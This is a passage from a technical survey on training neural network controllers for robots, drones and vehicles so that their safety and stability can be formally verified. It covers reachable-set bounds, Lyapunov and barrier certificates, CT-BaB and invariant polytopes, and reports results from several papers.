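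These sets show that suitable commands exist, and the network has to learn them. For each step, training samples states from the zonotope, including many near its boundary, and penalises the distance between the next state and the centre of the next zonotope. Xu and colleagues scale this distance so that a value of at most 1 means the next state is inside that zonotope, with a margin for noise. An additional penalty grows exponentially as the distance rises above 1. The loss does not use bounds on the network, so loose bounds cannot distort training.

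They tested this on a car with three state variables and three obstacles, from three different starting points. Training used only 70 sample states per step and took seven to nine minutes for each starting point. In each case, all 1,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target. This was also true when they enlarged one of the start sets by up to 30 percent.

Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction to turn these runs into a statistical guarantee. If a new run is drawn in the same way as the 1,000 test runs, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to be the worst. So the new run has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of being worse than all the others, which gives a 99.9 percent guarantee. The guarantee covers randomly drawn starting states and noise, not the worst case.

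They state that the network has no formal guarantee, and argue that reachability tools cannot handle the long horizons that tracking requires. But their backward sets might make a proof easier than they suggest. A verifier would only have to show, separately for each step, that the network sends every state in one zonotope into the next. CROWN can bound the linear functions of the next state that determine the scaled distance in the training loss. Each check would start from a fixed zonotope instead of the previous check's result, so looseness in the bounds would not build up over the horizon.

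## Training over long horizons and with reinforcement learning

Chaudhury and colleagues checked their unicycle and quadrotor controllers over 20 to 24 steps. A drone that updates its command every 0.02 seconds completes 24 steps in about half a second. Using the same kind of loss over longer runs causes problems with gradients and memory. The scalar loop shows how the gradients fail.

### How the loss breaks down

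Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so after T steps from [−1, 1] the reachable set has half-width |1 − k|ᵀ. CROWN with the best slopes computes this half-width exactly for both gains in the table, so loose bounds do not affect the numbers.

| Steps | Half-width, k = 2.3 | Its gradient in k | Half-width, k = 0.5 | Its gradient in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 106 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
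| 50 | 498,000 | 19 million | 10⁻¹⁵ | −10⁻¹³ |

With k = 2.3 the gradient has the right sign, but a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.001 would change k by 19,000. Optimisers such as Adam avoid that jump by rescaling the gradient. They don't help when the loss sums over many start sets, because the reachable sets that have grown most then determine almost the whole gradient.

Loose bounds can grow in the same way even when the loop is stable. With k = 0.5, interval bounds reach a half-width of about 640 million after 50 steps, although the true set has shrunk to almost nothing. A controller with random weights is likely to have both large true sets and loose bounds. Shen and Chou warn that this can make training over a long horizon unstable from the start.

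Memory is the other limit, because automatic differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation until it has computed the gradient. Bounding step k directly from the start set requires a computation graph with k copies of the plant and controller, and a loss over many steps needs a separate graph for each step. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, point out that these graphs soon exceed the memory of a typical GPU.

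### Extending the proof one step at a time

Wu and colleagues combine bounds with reinforcement learning, in which a controller acts in simulation, receives a reward at each step, and adjusts its weights to collect more. They want a controller that earns a high reward and is provably safe for K steps. Their plant model is a small ReLU network, so α,β-CROWN can bound the plant and controller together. Training proceeds as follows:

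1. Train a controller with an existing safe reinforcement-learning method, which discourages violations in simulation but proves nothing.
2. Cut the start set into a grid of boxes.
3. Starting with k = 1, bound the state after k steps from every box, and collect the boxes whose bound touches the unsafe set.
4. Train on the collected boxes until none remain or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
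5. Store every box whose bound comes close to the unsafe set, along with the step at which it does so. Then raise k by one and return to step 3.

This is a form of curriculum learning, in which the task gets harder as training goes on. By the time training reaches step 30, the controller has already learned to behave safely over the first 29 steps, which also tends to keep the bounds on those steps tight. But changing the weights to fix step 30 can cause a failure at step 12. To guard against this, the loss still includes the stored boxes at the steps where they came close to failing.

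The loss adds two parts, L_RL + λ·L_bound. L_RL is the usual loss of the reinforcement-learning method, and L_bound sums a penalty over the failing and stored boxes. If the unsafe set is the interval [a, b] and the bound is [p, q], the penalty is

max(q − a, 0) · max(b − p, 0).

The product is zero when the two intervals don't overlap, and it remains useful when the bound contains the whole unsafe set. For example, if [1.2, 2] is unsafe and the bound is [0, 3], the length of the overlap is 0.8 and doesn't change if the bound shrinks slightly. The product is (3 − 1.2) × (2 − 0) = 3.6, and it falls as either end of the bound moves inward.

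Wu and colleagues set λ, the weight on L_bound, in proportion to L_RL / L_bound, up to a maximum. The weight rises as L_bound shrinks, so the last few failing boxes still influence training. Wu and colleagues also limit L_bound to a fixed range to keep training stable.

Training can keep memory use independent of the horizon's length by dividing the horizon into segments and differentiating only through the last one. The verifier computes a box at the end of each segment and starts the next from that box. Training treats the box at the start of the last segment as fixed, so the gradient omits the weights' effect on earlier steps. In the scalar loop, with a horizon of T steps and segments of s steps, the gradient keeps its sign but shrinks to s/T of its full size. With several state variables, its direction can change too. Restarting from a box also brings back some of the wrapping effect.

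Training with segments also saves a lot of time when the horizon is long. For lane following with a horizon of five steps, 20 training epochs on one box took 9.4 seconds with segments and 9.6 without. With a horizon of 20 steps, they took 24.8 seconds with segments and 185.5 without.

### Several controllers for one start set

If some boxes remain unproved when the procedure ends, Wu and colleagues group them by the constraint they violate, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and retrain a copy of the controller for each group. They verify each copy on its own group and repeat the process for any boxes that remain unproved. The finished system has a table that assigns a controller to each region of the start set. It looks up the starting state once and uses the same controller for the whole run.

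This makes each training problem easier, because a new controller can't invalidate the proofs of the others. For a planar drone with fixed obstacles, a single controller was provably safe for 50 steps from 97.6 percent of the start regions, and four controllers covered all of them. For a drone moving in three dimensions, a single controller was provably safe for 15 steps from only 74.7 percent. The table requires an accurate reading of the starting state, because a sensor error near the border between two regions could select a controller whose proof does not cover the true start.

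### Verified horizons and their cost

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement-learning methods that do not train on bounds. The verified horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier can prove the system safe from the entire start set.

| Task | State variables | Verified horizon | Best baseline horizon | Reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
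| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The drones update their commands every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. In much longer simulations of 500 steps, Wu and colleagues' controllers remained safe throughout from all 10 million starts sampled for each task.

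A verified horizon ends at the first step where even one start region is unproved, so the baselines have short horizons despite doing well in simulation. In lane following, the baseline RESPO stayed safe in at least 99.9 percent of simulated runs, and the verifier proved 99.8 percent of its start regions safe for 80 steps. Its verified horizon is only 7 steps because at least one region was unproved at step 8.

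Some of these failures reflect unsafe behavior by the controller. Wu and colleagues round percentages down, so a score of 99.9 means that at least one sampled run was unsafe. No verifier could prove RESPO safe for 80 steps from the entire start set. Looseness matters more for the planar drone with fixed obstacles, where the baseline PPO-PID was safe for 50 steps from 99.3 percent of sampled starts, but the verifier proved fewer than 0.1 percent of its regions safe over that horizon.

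The reward fell by far the most in lane following. At each step the vehicle earns e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the target state of driving at the right speed in the middle of the lane. Over 500 steps, a reward of 383 corresponds to a constant distance of 0.27, and 214 to a distance of 0.85. The vehicle is safe but follows its target much less closely. In the other four tasks the reward was within 16 percent of the best baseline's, and with moving obstacles on the road it was slightly higher.

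### Training models and controllers with DiffReach

Shen and Chou use their DiffReach engine to train plant models as well as controllers. A plant model learns to predict recorded motion over many steps, and a controller learns to imitate an existing controller, both in its commands and in the states that follow. To each of these losses they add a penalty on the reachable sets,

λ · log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the widths of all the boxes, over every state variable and every step. Unlike a volume term, this sum is large for a long, thin box.

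The logarithm keeps the gradient at a reasonable size. In the scalar loop with k = 2.3 and 50 steps, V is 4.3 million. Its gradient with respect to k is 155 million, while the gradient of log(1 + V) is 36. The logarithm also keeps start sets with large V from dominating the loss. If one start set gives V = 4 million and another gives V = 40, halving either one lowers the loss by about 0.7. Without the logarithm, halving the larger one would lower the loss 100,000 times as much as halving the smaller one.

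Training begins with one-step predictions and gradually extends the horizon while shrinking the start sets from a large radius to the one the task requires. Certified training of image classifiers usually does the opposite, starting with no disturbance and increasing it. Shrinking probably works here because of how log(1 + V) behaves. When V is far below 1, the penalty has almost no curvature and its gradient is proportional to the radius. In the scalar loop with k = 2.3 and one step, a start radius of 0.01 gives a gradient of 0.02, and a radius of 0.1 gives 0.16. Large start sets therefore give a useful gradient at short horizons, while smaller ones keep V from exploding at long horizons.

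Shen and Chou tested the training on a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object across a table. For each of 1,000 random start sets, they compared the computed sets with the spread of 64 simulated runs. Training with the penalty made the computed sets much tighter and only slightly worsened prediction and tracking.

A tighter reachable set is less clearly an improvement for a plant model than for a controller. The penalty rewards a model that reacts weakly to changes in its input, even if the real plant reacts strongly. The prediction loss counteracts this, but only where there are data.

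### Planning with reachable sets

Model predictive control then uses the trained models to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first few commands and plans again. Shen and Chou's planner samples many command sequences. For each one, it predicts the motion, computes the reachable sets and adds a penalty to the task objective if the sets touch an obstacle or grow too large. Finally, it refines the best sequence with gradient steps. The penalty discourages unsafe sequences but doesn't rule them out, so the chosen sequence still needs a separate safety check.

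They compared three combinations under disturbances of different sizes:

- planning with reachable sets, using models trained with the penalty;
- ordinary planning with the same models;
- ordinary planning with ordinary models.

With small disturbances or none, all three had similar success rates. Under large disturbances, planning with reachable sets had the highest success rate, and ordinary planning with ordinary models did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed run, the ordinary planner placed the pusher so close to the T-shaped object that a disturbance made them touch, and the robot never recovered.

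The planner also ran on a Kuka robot arm pushing a real object. It produced about ten plans a second, or five with gradient refinement. The hardware demonstration did not measure success rates, so the evidence for greater robustness comes from simulation. Shen and Chou note that the guarantees apply to the learned model, and that motion involving contact remains difficult for their method.

### Giving each output its own gradient

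A different approach is to make the network itself less sensitive, without following its effects around the loop. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed this for image classifiers. They pass a zonotope of possible inputs through the network and minimise

(1 − τ) · ℓ(centre of the output set) + (τ/ε) · size of the output set.

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, ε is the size of the input disturbance, and τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The zonotope's size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in its vectors, divided by the number of outputs.

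Differentiating this loss with respect to the zonotope's centre and vectors gives another zonotope, which Koller and colleagues call a gradient set. It assigns a gradient to each possible output. In the scalar loop, a zonotope encloses each neuron as ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4, so the next state is

x⁺ = (1 − k)β₀ − (k/4)β₁ + (k/4)β₂,

with each β between −1 and 1. For k = 0.5 the size is 0.53, and the size term gives an output y the gradient y/0.53. An output of 0.75 therefore has gradient 1.41, and an output of −0.75 has gradient −1.41. Moving against these gradients pulls both outputs towards the centre.

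The network has only one set of weights, so the method combines all these gradients into a single update. This update equals the ordinary gradient of the loss, which automatic differentiation would also compute. The difference from interval training is the loss, which measures the spread of the whole output set instead of one worst case.

Koller and colleagues compared their method with two interval-based methods and reported the average of the best three of five runs. "Proved" is the share of test images they could prove robust with a single zonotope pass, without splitting.

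| Images | Proved, set-based | Proved, best interval method | Accuracy, set-based | Accuracy, best interval method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| House numbers | 39.6% | 46.9% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 37.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 54.2% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.02% | 3.7% | 16.7% | 13.7% |

Set-based training gave higher ordinary accuracy on all four datasets, but it had the higher proved share only on the digits. Training on adversarial examples gave the highest accuracy on all four, but the zonotope pass proved none of those networks' answers. The weight on size, τ, needs careful tuning. On the digits, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the proved share from 89.4 to 94.0 percent in one series of tests, but raising it to 0.3 reduced the share to 88.9 percent.

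### When tighter bounds train worse networks

On the scalar loop, the zonotope bound is looser than CROWN's best bound for every k between 0 and 1, but it trains a better controller. Its half-width, 1 − k/2, falls until k reaches 1, so following its gradient raises k to 1, which gives the best possible controller. Minimising CROWN's bound stops at k = 2/3.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, investigated why intervals had likewise often beaten tighter relaxations on image classifiers. They concluded that, besides being tight, the bound should change continuously with the weights and not be too sensitive to them.

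CROWN's usual rule for choosing slopes is discontinuous. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−1, u]. The rule sets the lower slope to 0 when u is 0.99 and to 1 when u is 1.01, so the lower bound on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the CROWN loss jump, and the jump does not show up in the gradient. Choosing the best slope each time removes this jump but requires more computation per update.

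Later results show that tighter bounds can help if training handles them well. Koller and colleagues trained digit classifiers with their loss and three ways of computing the sets. The final verifier proved 96.1 percent of cases after training with their own zonotopes, the tightest of the three, and 95.4 percent after training with intervals. Zonotopes with an older, looser enclosure averaged 94.4 percent and varied widely between runs, so tightness alone did not determine the ranking. The test somewhat favours zonotopes because the final verifier used them.

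Another remedy is to keep the bounding method but apply it to a smaller set. SABR, one of the two interval methods in the comparison, trains on a small box inside the full range of disturbances. This tightens the bounds, but the loss no longer covers every disturbance, so a verifier has to establish the guarantee after training.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wendl, Koller and colleagues, extends the method to controllers with noisy sensors. It starts from DDPG, which trains two networks, an actor that serves as the controller and a critic that estimates the total future reward of a command in a given state. Ordinary DDPG adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

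In the set-based version, the actor receives a box of possible readings around the true state, and a zonotope encloses the resulting commands. The centre of that set follows the usual DDPG gradient. An added term reduces the logarithm of the set's width, so that noise in the readings changes the command less. The simulated plant receives only the central command, with DDPG's usual exploration noise added.

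The bounds therefore cover only one pass through the actor and are not propagated around the closed loop. Neither memory use nor gradient size depends on the horizon, which avoids the main difficulties of a loss on reachable sets. But training does not directly test whether the closed loop's reachable sets touch an obstacle, so a verifier has to check that later.

The logarithm also leads to more cautious controllers. If the command is −kx and the readings may be off by up to ε, the command set has width 2kε. The derivative of the width's logarithm with respect to the gain k is 1/k, so the pressure to reduce the gain grows as the gain shrinks, and only the reward counteracts it. Consistent with this, in experiments with sensor noise, the most robust controller for a drone moving up and down flew more slowly and reached its target later than the others.

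Wendl and colleagues tested the method on this drone, a pendulum, a navigation task and a planar drone, with five training runs for each. They used CORA to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward under increasing sensor noise. As the noise grew, the set-based controllers kept higher bounds than controllers trained with ordinary DDPG or with two methods that use adversarial readings. With little noise, the more cautious set-based version did worse than the others.

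The two adversarial methods did best against the attacks they had trained on, but their guaranteed rewards were close to those of ordinary DDPG. This may be partly because CORA's bounds are loose, since it computes a low guaranteed reward for a controller that is hard to bound, even if the controller performs well. The guaranteed reward is still the relevant measure for choosing a controller that must be verified. In the navigation task, some simulated runs of the ordinary controller hit the obstacle, while CORA proved the set-based controller safe.

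Applying sets only to the actor made training take 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as with ordinary DDPG. Applying them to the critic as well made it take four to five times as long, and storing a set of commands for every past step used a lot of memory. The benefit was that the set-based critic was less cautious at low noise.

Reinforcement learning can also train a controller together with a certificate that is not limited to a finite time horizon. In *Joint Differentiable Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) solve two nested problems, one that improves the controller's reward and one that searches for a certificate, and use gradients from both to adjust the controller. Their certificates are Lyapunov functions, for stability, and barrier functions, for safety, rather than reachable sets. A barrier function's values on the starting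 states and on the unsafe states lie on opposite sides of a level that the system can never cross. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines set-based methods with certificates by using zonotopes to train and verify a neural barrier function at the same time.

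## Training for guarantees with no time limit

A proof over 50 steps does not cover step 51. The safety proof for the planar drones of Wu and colleagues, for example, covers only one second.

Two kinds of proof have no time limit, and both examine only a single step. An invariant set shows that the state never leaves it, as Chaudhury and colleagues showed for their unicycle. A Lyapunov function V also shows that the state converges to its resting point. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

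V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1 percent of its starting value within 44 steps. For the scalar loop with k = 0.5, V = x² is a Lyapunov function because its next value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x².

The verifier follows the loop for only one step, so looseness does not build up. However, the condition must hold at every state in a region, including states that no run from the start set would visit. The method also requires finding V, usually by training it together with the controller.

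### From a level set to a box

The natural region for a Lyapunov proof is a level set {V < ρ}, because a trajectory that starts there cannot leave while V is decreasing. But the shape of this set depends on V, which changes during training, and methods that compute bounds need a box as input. Older methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box B around the resting point, and their guarantee covered only the largest level set that fits inside B.

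This leaves out much of the region. Yang and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 0.9x with two state variables, where V is the sum of their squares and B is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Every run from the square stays inside and converges, but the largest disc in the square covers only 79 percent of it. The share covered shrinks as the number of variables grows. A ball fills 8 percent of its surrounding box in six dimensions and 1.6 percent in eight.

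The older argument also has a gap, because in discrete time the state can jump over the edge of B and land at a point outside where V is low. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who still use the two-stage approach, close this gap by keeping ρ below the smallest value of V at any point outside B that the state can reach in one step.

The weaker condition that Yang and colleagues train on avoids both problems. Let S be the set of all states in B with V(x) < ρ. Every x in B must satisfy

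V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B].

This is enough to prove convergence from S. For any x in S, V(x) < ρ, so the part in brackets must hold. Then x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so x⁺ is also in S. S is therefore invariant, and the same argument applies at every later step. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero. Since the state stays in the bounded box B, and V is continuous and zero only at the resting point, the state must converge to that point.

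To check this condition over B, α,β-CROWN rewrites "R, or (P and Q)" as "(R or P) and (R or Q)" and proves the two parts separately. Yang and colleagues then search for the largest ρ that passes by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. When they applied the new condition to networks trained by an earlier method, they proved larger regions for them.

V also has to be positive away from the resting point x\*, and the formula for V can guarantee this without a check. Yang and colleagues use either

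V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁

or the quadratic function (x − x\*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*). Here φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also try a network that keeps V between (μ²/2)‖x‖² and (ν²/2)‖x‖², for chosen constants μ and ν and a resting point at zero. This limits how elongated the region can be, because its farthest boundary point is at most ν/μ times as far from the resting point as its nearest.

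Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance for the resting point, which slightly weakens the result. Their proof shows only that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ε, so V is guaranteed to settle only to about ε/κ. In one of their examples, κ is 0.1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, so V settles to no more than 10⁻⁵. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point from the check, and they likewise note that this does not prove convergence to the exact point.

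### Training on bounds with CT-BaB

Shi and colleagues train on guaranteed bounds as well as on counterexamples, in a method called CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound). Its violation function is nearly the same as that of Yang and colleagues:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + H(x⁺)},

where H(x⁺) again measures how far x⁺ lies outside B. The either-or condition holds at x exactly when g(x) ≤ 0.

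For a box C, let ḡ(C) be a guaranteed upper bound on g over the whole of C, and let x_C be the worst state that projected gradient descent finds in C. CT-BaB minimises

average over all boxes C of [ReLU(ḡ(C) + ε) + λ·ReLU(g(x_C) + ε)] + L_size,

with λ and ε both set to 0.0001. The bound comes from a backward CROWN pass through one graph that contains the plant, the controller and V, with intervals supplying the ranges of the hidden neurons. The counterexample term helps to remove real violations early, so that the rest of training can concentrate on making the networks provable.

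The bounds must hold over all of B, whereas for images they only need to cover a tiny neighbourhood of each training example. A single bound over B would be far too loose, so B is split into boxes. Making all the boxes equally small uses far more of them than necessary, as the scalar loop shows. Let k = 0.5, V = x² and κ = 0.1, and bound V(x⁺) and 0.9V(x) separately. On a box [a, b] to the right of zero, V(x⁺) is at most 0.25b² and 0.9V(x) is at least 0.9a², so the proof succeeds if b is no more than 1.9 times a. Boxes can therefore be wider the farther they are from the resting point. Halving only the undecided boxes covers everything from 0.001 to 1 with 20 boxes, while a uniform grid needs about 2,000.

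CT-BaB therefore splits the boxes during training:

1. Divide B into a grid, with roughly as many boxes as one training batch holds (30,000).
2. Bound g over every box and update the controller and V.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box whose bound is still positive. Try each side in turn, and keep the split that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
4. Return to step 2 with the new boxes.

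Trying each side takes extra computation but avoids the weakness of α,β-CROWN's usual score, which ignores how much a split will tighten the relaxations. If a change in the weights undoes an earlier proof for a box, the method splits that box too.

### Keeping the region from collapsing

Training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region S until the guarantee is almost worthless. For example, if V = cx² and ρ = 1, raising c to a million shrinks S to |x| < 0.001. Almost every state in B then has V ≥ ρ and passes whatever the controller does.

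L_size prevents this. At each update, training draws random states from B and counts how many lie in S. If their share is below a target, the loss includes

L_size = 0.1 × average of ReLU(V(x) − ρ + ε),

which pushes V down at states outside S. Above the target, L_size is zero. (The printed formula has the signs of ρ and ε reversed, but the accompanying text describes this version.) Yang and colleagues had a similar term, but it required hand-picked states, which they chose with the help of a classical linear controller. In CT-BaB the target share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tuned for each system. They used 60 to 90 percent for the pendulum and for a vehicle following a path, and 10 percent for the other systems.

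### Reusing the boxes in the final proof

Training usually ends with some boxes undecided, up to 6 percent in these experiments, so α,β-CROWN has to finish the proof. By default it would start again from all of B and probably split it differently, so Shi and colleagues modified it to start from the boxes that training produced. This does not weaken the proof, because those boxes cover all of B and α,β-CROWN checks each one with the final weights.

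The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample method of Yang and colleagues. "Region" is the share of the box B that lies in the proved region S.

| System | States | Region, counterexamples | Region, CT-BaB | Verification, counterexamples | Verification, CT-BaB | With reused boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 42% | 88% | 33 s | 12 s | 1.8 s |
| Path following, large steering limit | 2 | 51% | 58% | 39 s | 19 s | 3.0 s |
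| Pendulum, angle reading only | 4 | 27% | 52% | 94 s | 49 s | 5.3 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |
| Planar drone with laser sensor | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 8.9 h | Over 12 h | 0.8 h |

For the planar drone with a fully known state, CT-BaB cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and proved a region 16 times larger. Most of the speed-up came from training, since verification took only 144 seconds even without the reused boxes. For the drone with the laser sensor, the region was 164 times larger than the older controller's, but the proof depended on the reused boxes. Without them, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours, while verifying the older controller had taken 8.9 hours. Li and colleagues report only a fivefold speed-up for the planar drone, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper than the April 2026 version used here.

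Comparing volumes in six or eight dimensions exaggerates both how much the regions grew and how small they are. A region 164 times larger in eight dimensions is on average 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and one 16 times larger in six dimensions is 1.6 times as wide. V is quadratic for the drones, so S is an ellipsoid, cut off where it sticks out of the box. Even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8 percent of it. The planar drone's box also includes states in which the drone is upside down. Even so, training aimed for a guarantee covering 10 percent of the starting states in that box and reached only 1 percent.

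CT-BaB also moves work from verification into training. For the planar drone, training took 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for the counterexample method, but the total time for training and verification rose only from 1.24 hours to 1.51. With the laser sensor, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

The method will be hard to apply to larger systems because the number of boxes grows so quickly. The large-torque pendulum started with 58,080 boxes and ended with 68,686, and the final proof examined only 12 more. The planar drone started with 46,336 and ended with 29 million, and α,β-CROWN examined another 154 million. For the laser-equipped drone, it examined 2.7 billion, almost a million a second. All the controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, so the growth comes mainly from the number of state variables. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting neurons as well as inputs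 during training might extend the method to larger systems.

### Invariant polytopes

A method that only has to keep the state inside a set can avoid most of this splitting. If the plant moves continuously, the state can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is invariant if the motion never points outward at the boundary. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train controllers with one bound for each face of a polytope and none for its interior.

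For many machines, a box cannot be the set that the controller keeps the state inside forever. One example is a mass on a line with position p and speed v, which the controller pushes with force u, so ṗ = v and v̇ = u. At the corner p = 1, v = 1 of the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the position is increasing, so the state leaves the box at once, whatever the force. The set needs a slanted face that excludes states with both high position and high speed.

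Adding the requirement that p + v also lies in [−1, 1] provides one. With the controller u = −2p − 3v, we can check the upper faces by hand:

- On p = 1, the new requirement forces v ≤ 0, so the position does not increase.
- On v = 1, it forces p to lie between −1 and 0, so u lies between −3 and −1 and the speed falls.
- On p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v + u = −2(p + v) = −2, so it falls.

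The lower faces are mirror images, so the polytope is invariant.

To automate this, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat p, v and p + v as three separate variables, y₁, y₂ and y₃, which turns the polytope into part of a three-dimensional box. Before bounding the motion on a face, the method uses the equation y₃ = y₁ + y₂ to remove points that no real state can produce. In this example, it proves that the sum falls at a rate of at least 4/3 on the slanted face. The true rate is 2, but any positive lower bound is enough.

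The method can recover the state from the extra variables in more than one way. For instance, p equals both y₁ and y₃ − y₂, and the two formulas agree for every real state but can lead to different bounds. Training adjusts this choice together with the controller's weights, which Harapanahalli and Coogan found crucial in practice. The loss is an ordinary task loss plus a penalty on every face where the bound allows outward motion. Once all the faces pass with a small margin, the penalty is zero and training reduces only the task loss.

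Harapanahalli and Coogan compared their method with *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which trains the controller first and then verifies a level set of a Lyapunov function by sampling its boundary. The test system was a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle with three state variables, and each of its 11 physical parameters could be off by 2 percent. The polytope method took 150 seconds, including 139 to compile the code, while FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds. But the polytope's volume was about 100 times smaller than that of FI-ODE's set, which makes it nearly five times narrower in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set was larger because FI-ODE shapes it during training, whereas they fixed the polytope in advance.

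The advantage of checking only faces is clearer in larger systems. For a platoon of vehicles with a shared controller and disturbances of up to 10 percent in their acceleration, training took 43 seconds with 8 state variables and 25 minutes with 56, including compilation. The largest polytope has 168 faces, while halving the range of each of 56 variables once would produce 2⁵⁶ boxes. But a platoon is a favourable case, because each vehicle responds to only a few others. The proof also shows only that the state stays in the polytope, not that it converges.

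*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) presents a related method that handles ten state variables. It trains a controller and a way of measuring distance, and guarantees that any two nearby runs get closer by that measure. This property, called contraction, allows a drone to follow any path its motors can achieve. The method puts CROWN's bounds directly in the loss, and training a quadrotor controller took under ten minutes, not counting compilation.

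Their method depends on writing the condition in a form that the verifier can bound tightly. In a one-variable example, contraction requires an expression to be at most zero, and the expression can be written in two algebraically equal forms. Interval arithmetic bounds one form to [−5.75, 1.5], which does not prove contraction, and the other to [−5, 0], which does. The guarantee holds only while both runs remain in the region, and the method does not prove that the region is invariant.

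### Disturbances and uncertain plants

A persistent disturbance, such as wind, keeps pushing the state away from its resting point, so V cannot fall all the way to zero. Li and colleagues allow for this by letting the disturbance add up to a fixed amount v to V at each step:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v.

If v ≤ κρ and V is below ρ, V is still below ρ one step later. In the scalar loop x⁺ = 0.5x + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1 and V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and v is 0.1, so the state ends up within about v/κ = 0.2 of zero.

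Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use a more general condition called dissipativity. Let d be the disturbance and e the output that the controller should keep small. They require

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖².

Summing this inequality over a whole run cancels the intermediate values of V. Since V is never negative, the sum of ‖e‖² is at most γ² times the sum of ‖d‖², plus the starting value of V. So γ limits how strongly the disturbance d can affect e. A separate condition, V(x⁺) ≤ ρ, keeps the state in the region where the proof applies.

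The plant may also be uncertain. In one test, an unknown effect changes the motor's torque by up to 25 percent of the command in either direction. The change is 0.25·w·u, where u is the commanded torque and w can be any number between −1 and 1 at each step. α,β-CROWN treats w as another input, so the proof covers every such effect.

Junnarkar and colleagues train on random states and on violations found by gradient descent. They do not use bounds in the loss, and run α,β-CROWN only after training. Both tests used a pendulum and a controller with two internal memory variables. The table gives the area of the proved region, measured in the pendulum's angle and angular speed, with the total computing time in brackets.

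| Method | Disturbed pendulum | Uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite programming, original controller | 0.16 (2 s) | 0.80 (2 s) |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 (9 min) | 6.0 (21 min) |
| After training V only | 10.8 (36 min) | 7.1 (106 min) |
| After training V and the controller | 12.5 (32 min) | 8.1 (115 min) |

The final regions are 78 and 10 times as large as those from semidefinite programming, but most of this gain came from changing the verifier. Switching to α,β-CROWN made the disturbed pendulum's region 51 times as large without any training, because semidefinite programming has to replace the sine and the motor's torque limit with looser quadratic constraints. Training then enlarged the region by another 52 percent. Gradient descent found no violation up to an area of 13.1, which differs from the verified area by only 5 percent.

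The performance guarantee is weak because γ is 100. Under a constant disturbance at the permitted limit of 0.075 newton-metres, it allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, in a mix of radians and radians per second. The proof that the state stays in the region may therefore be more useful.

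## Judging what a passed check covers

A passed check proves a statement about a mathematical model of the control loop, in which the plant follows its equations exactly, the controller reads the state to within a stated error (often zero), and the network computes in exact real arithmetic. A real drone departs from each of these assumptions to some degree. Anyone judging the claim that its controller is "verified" needs to know how large each gap is and whether the proof allows for it.

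### When the plant differs from its model

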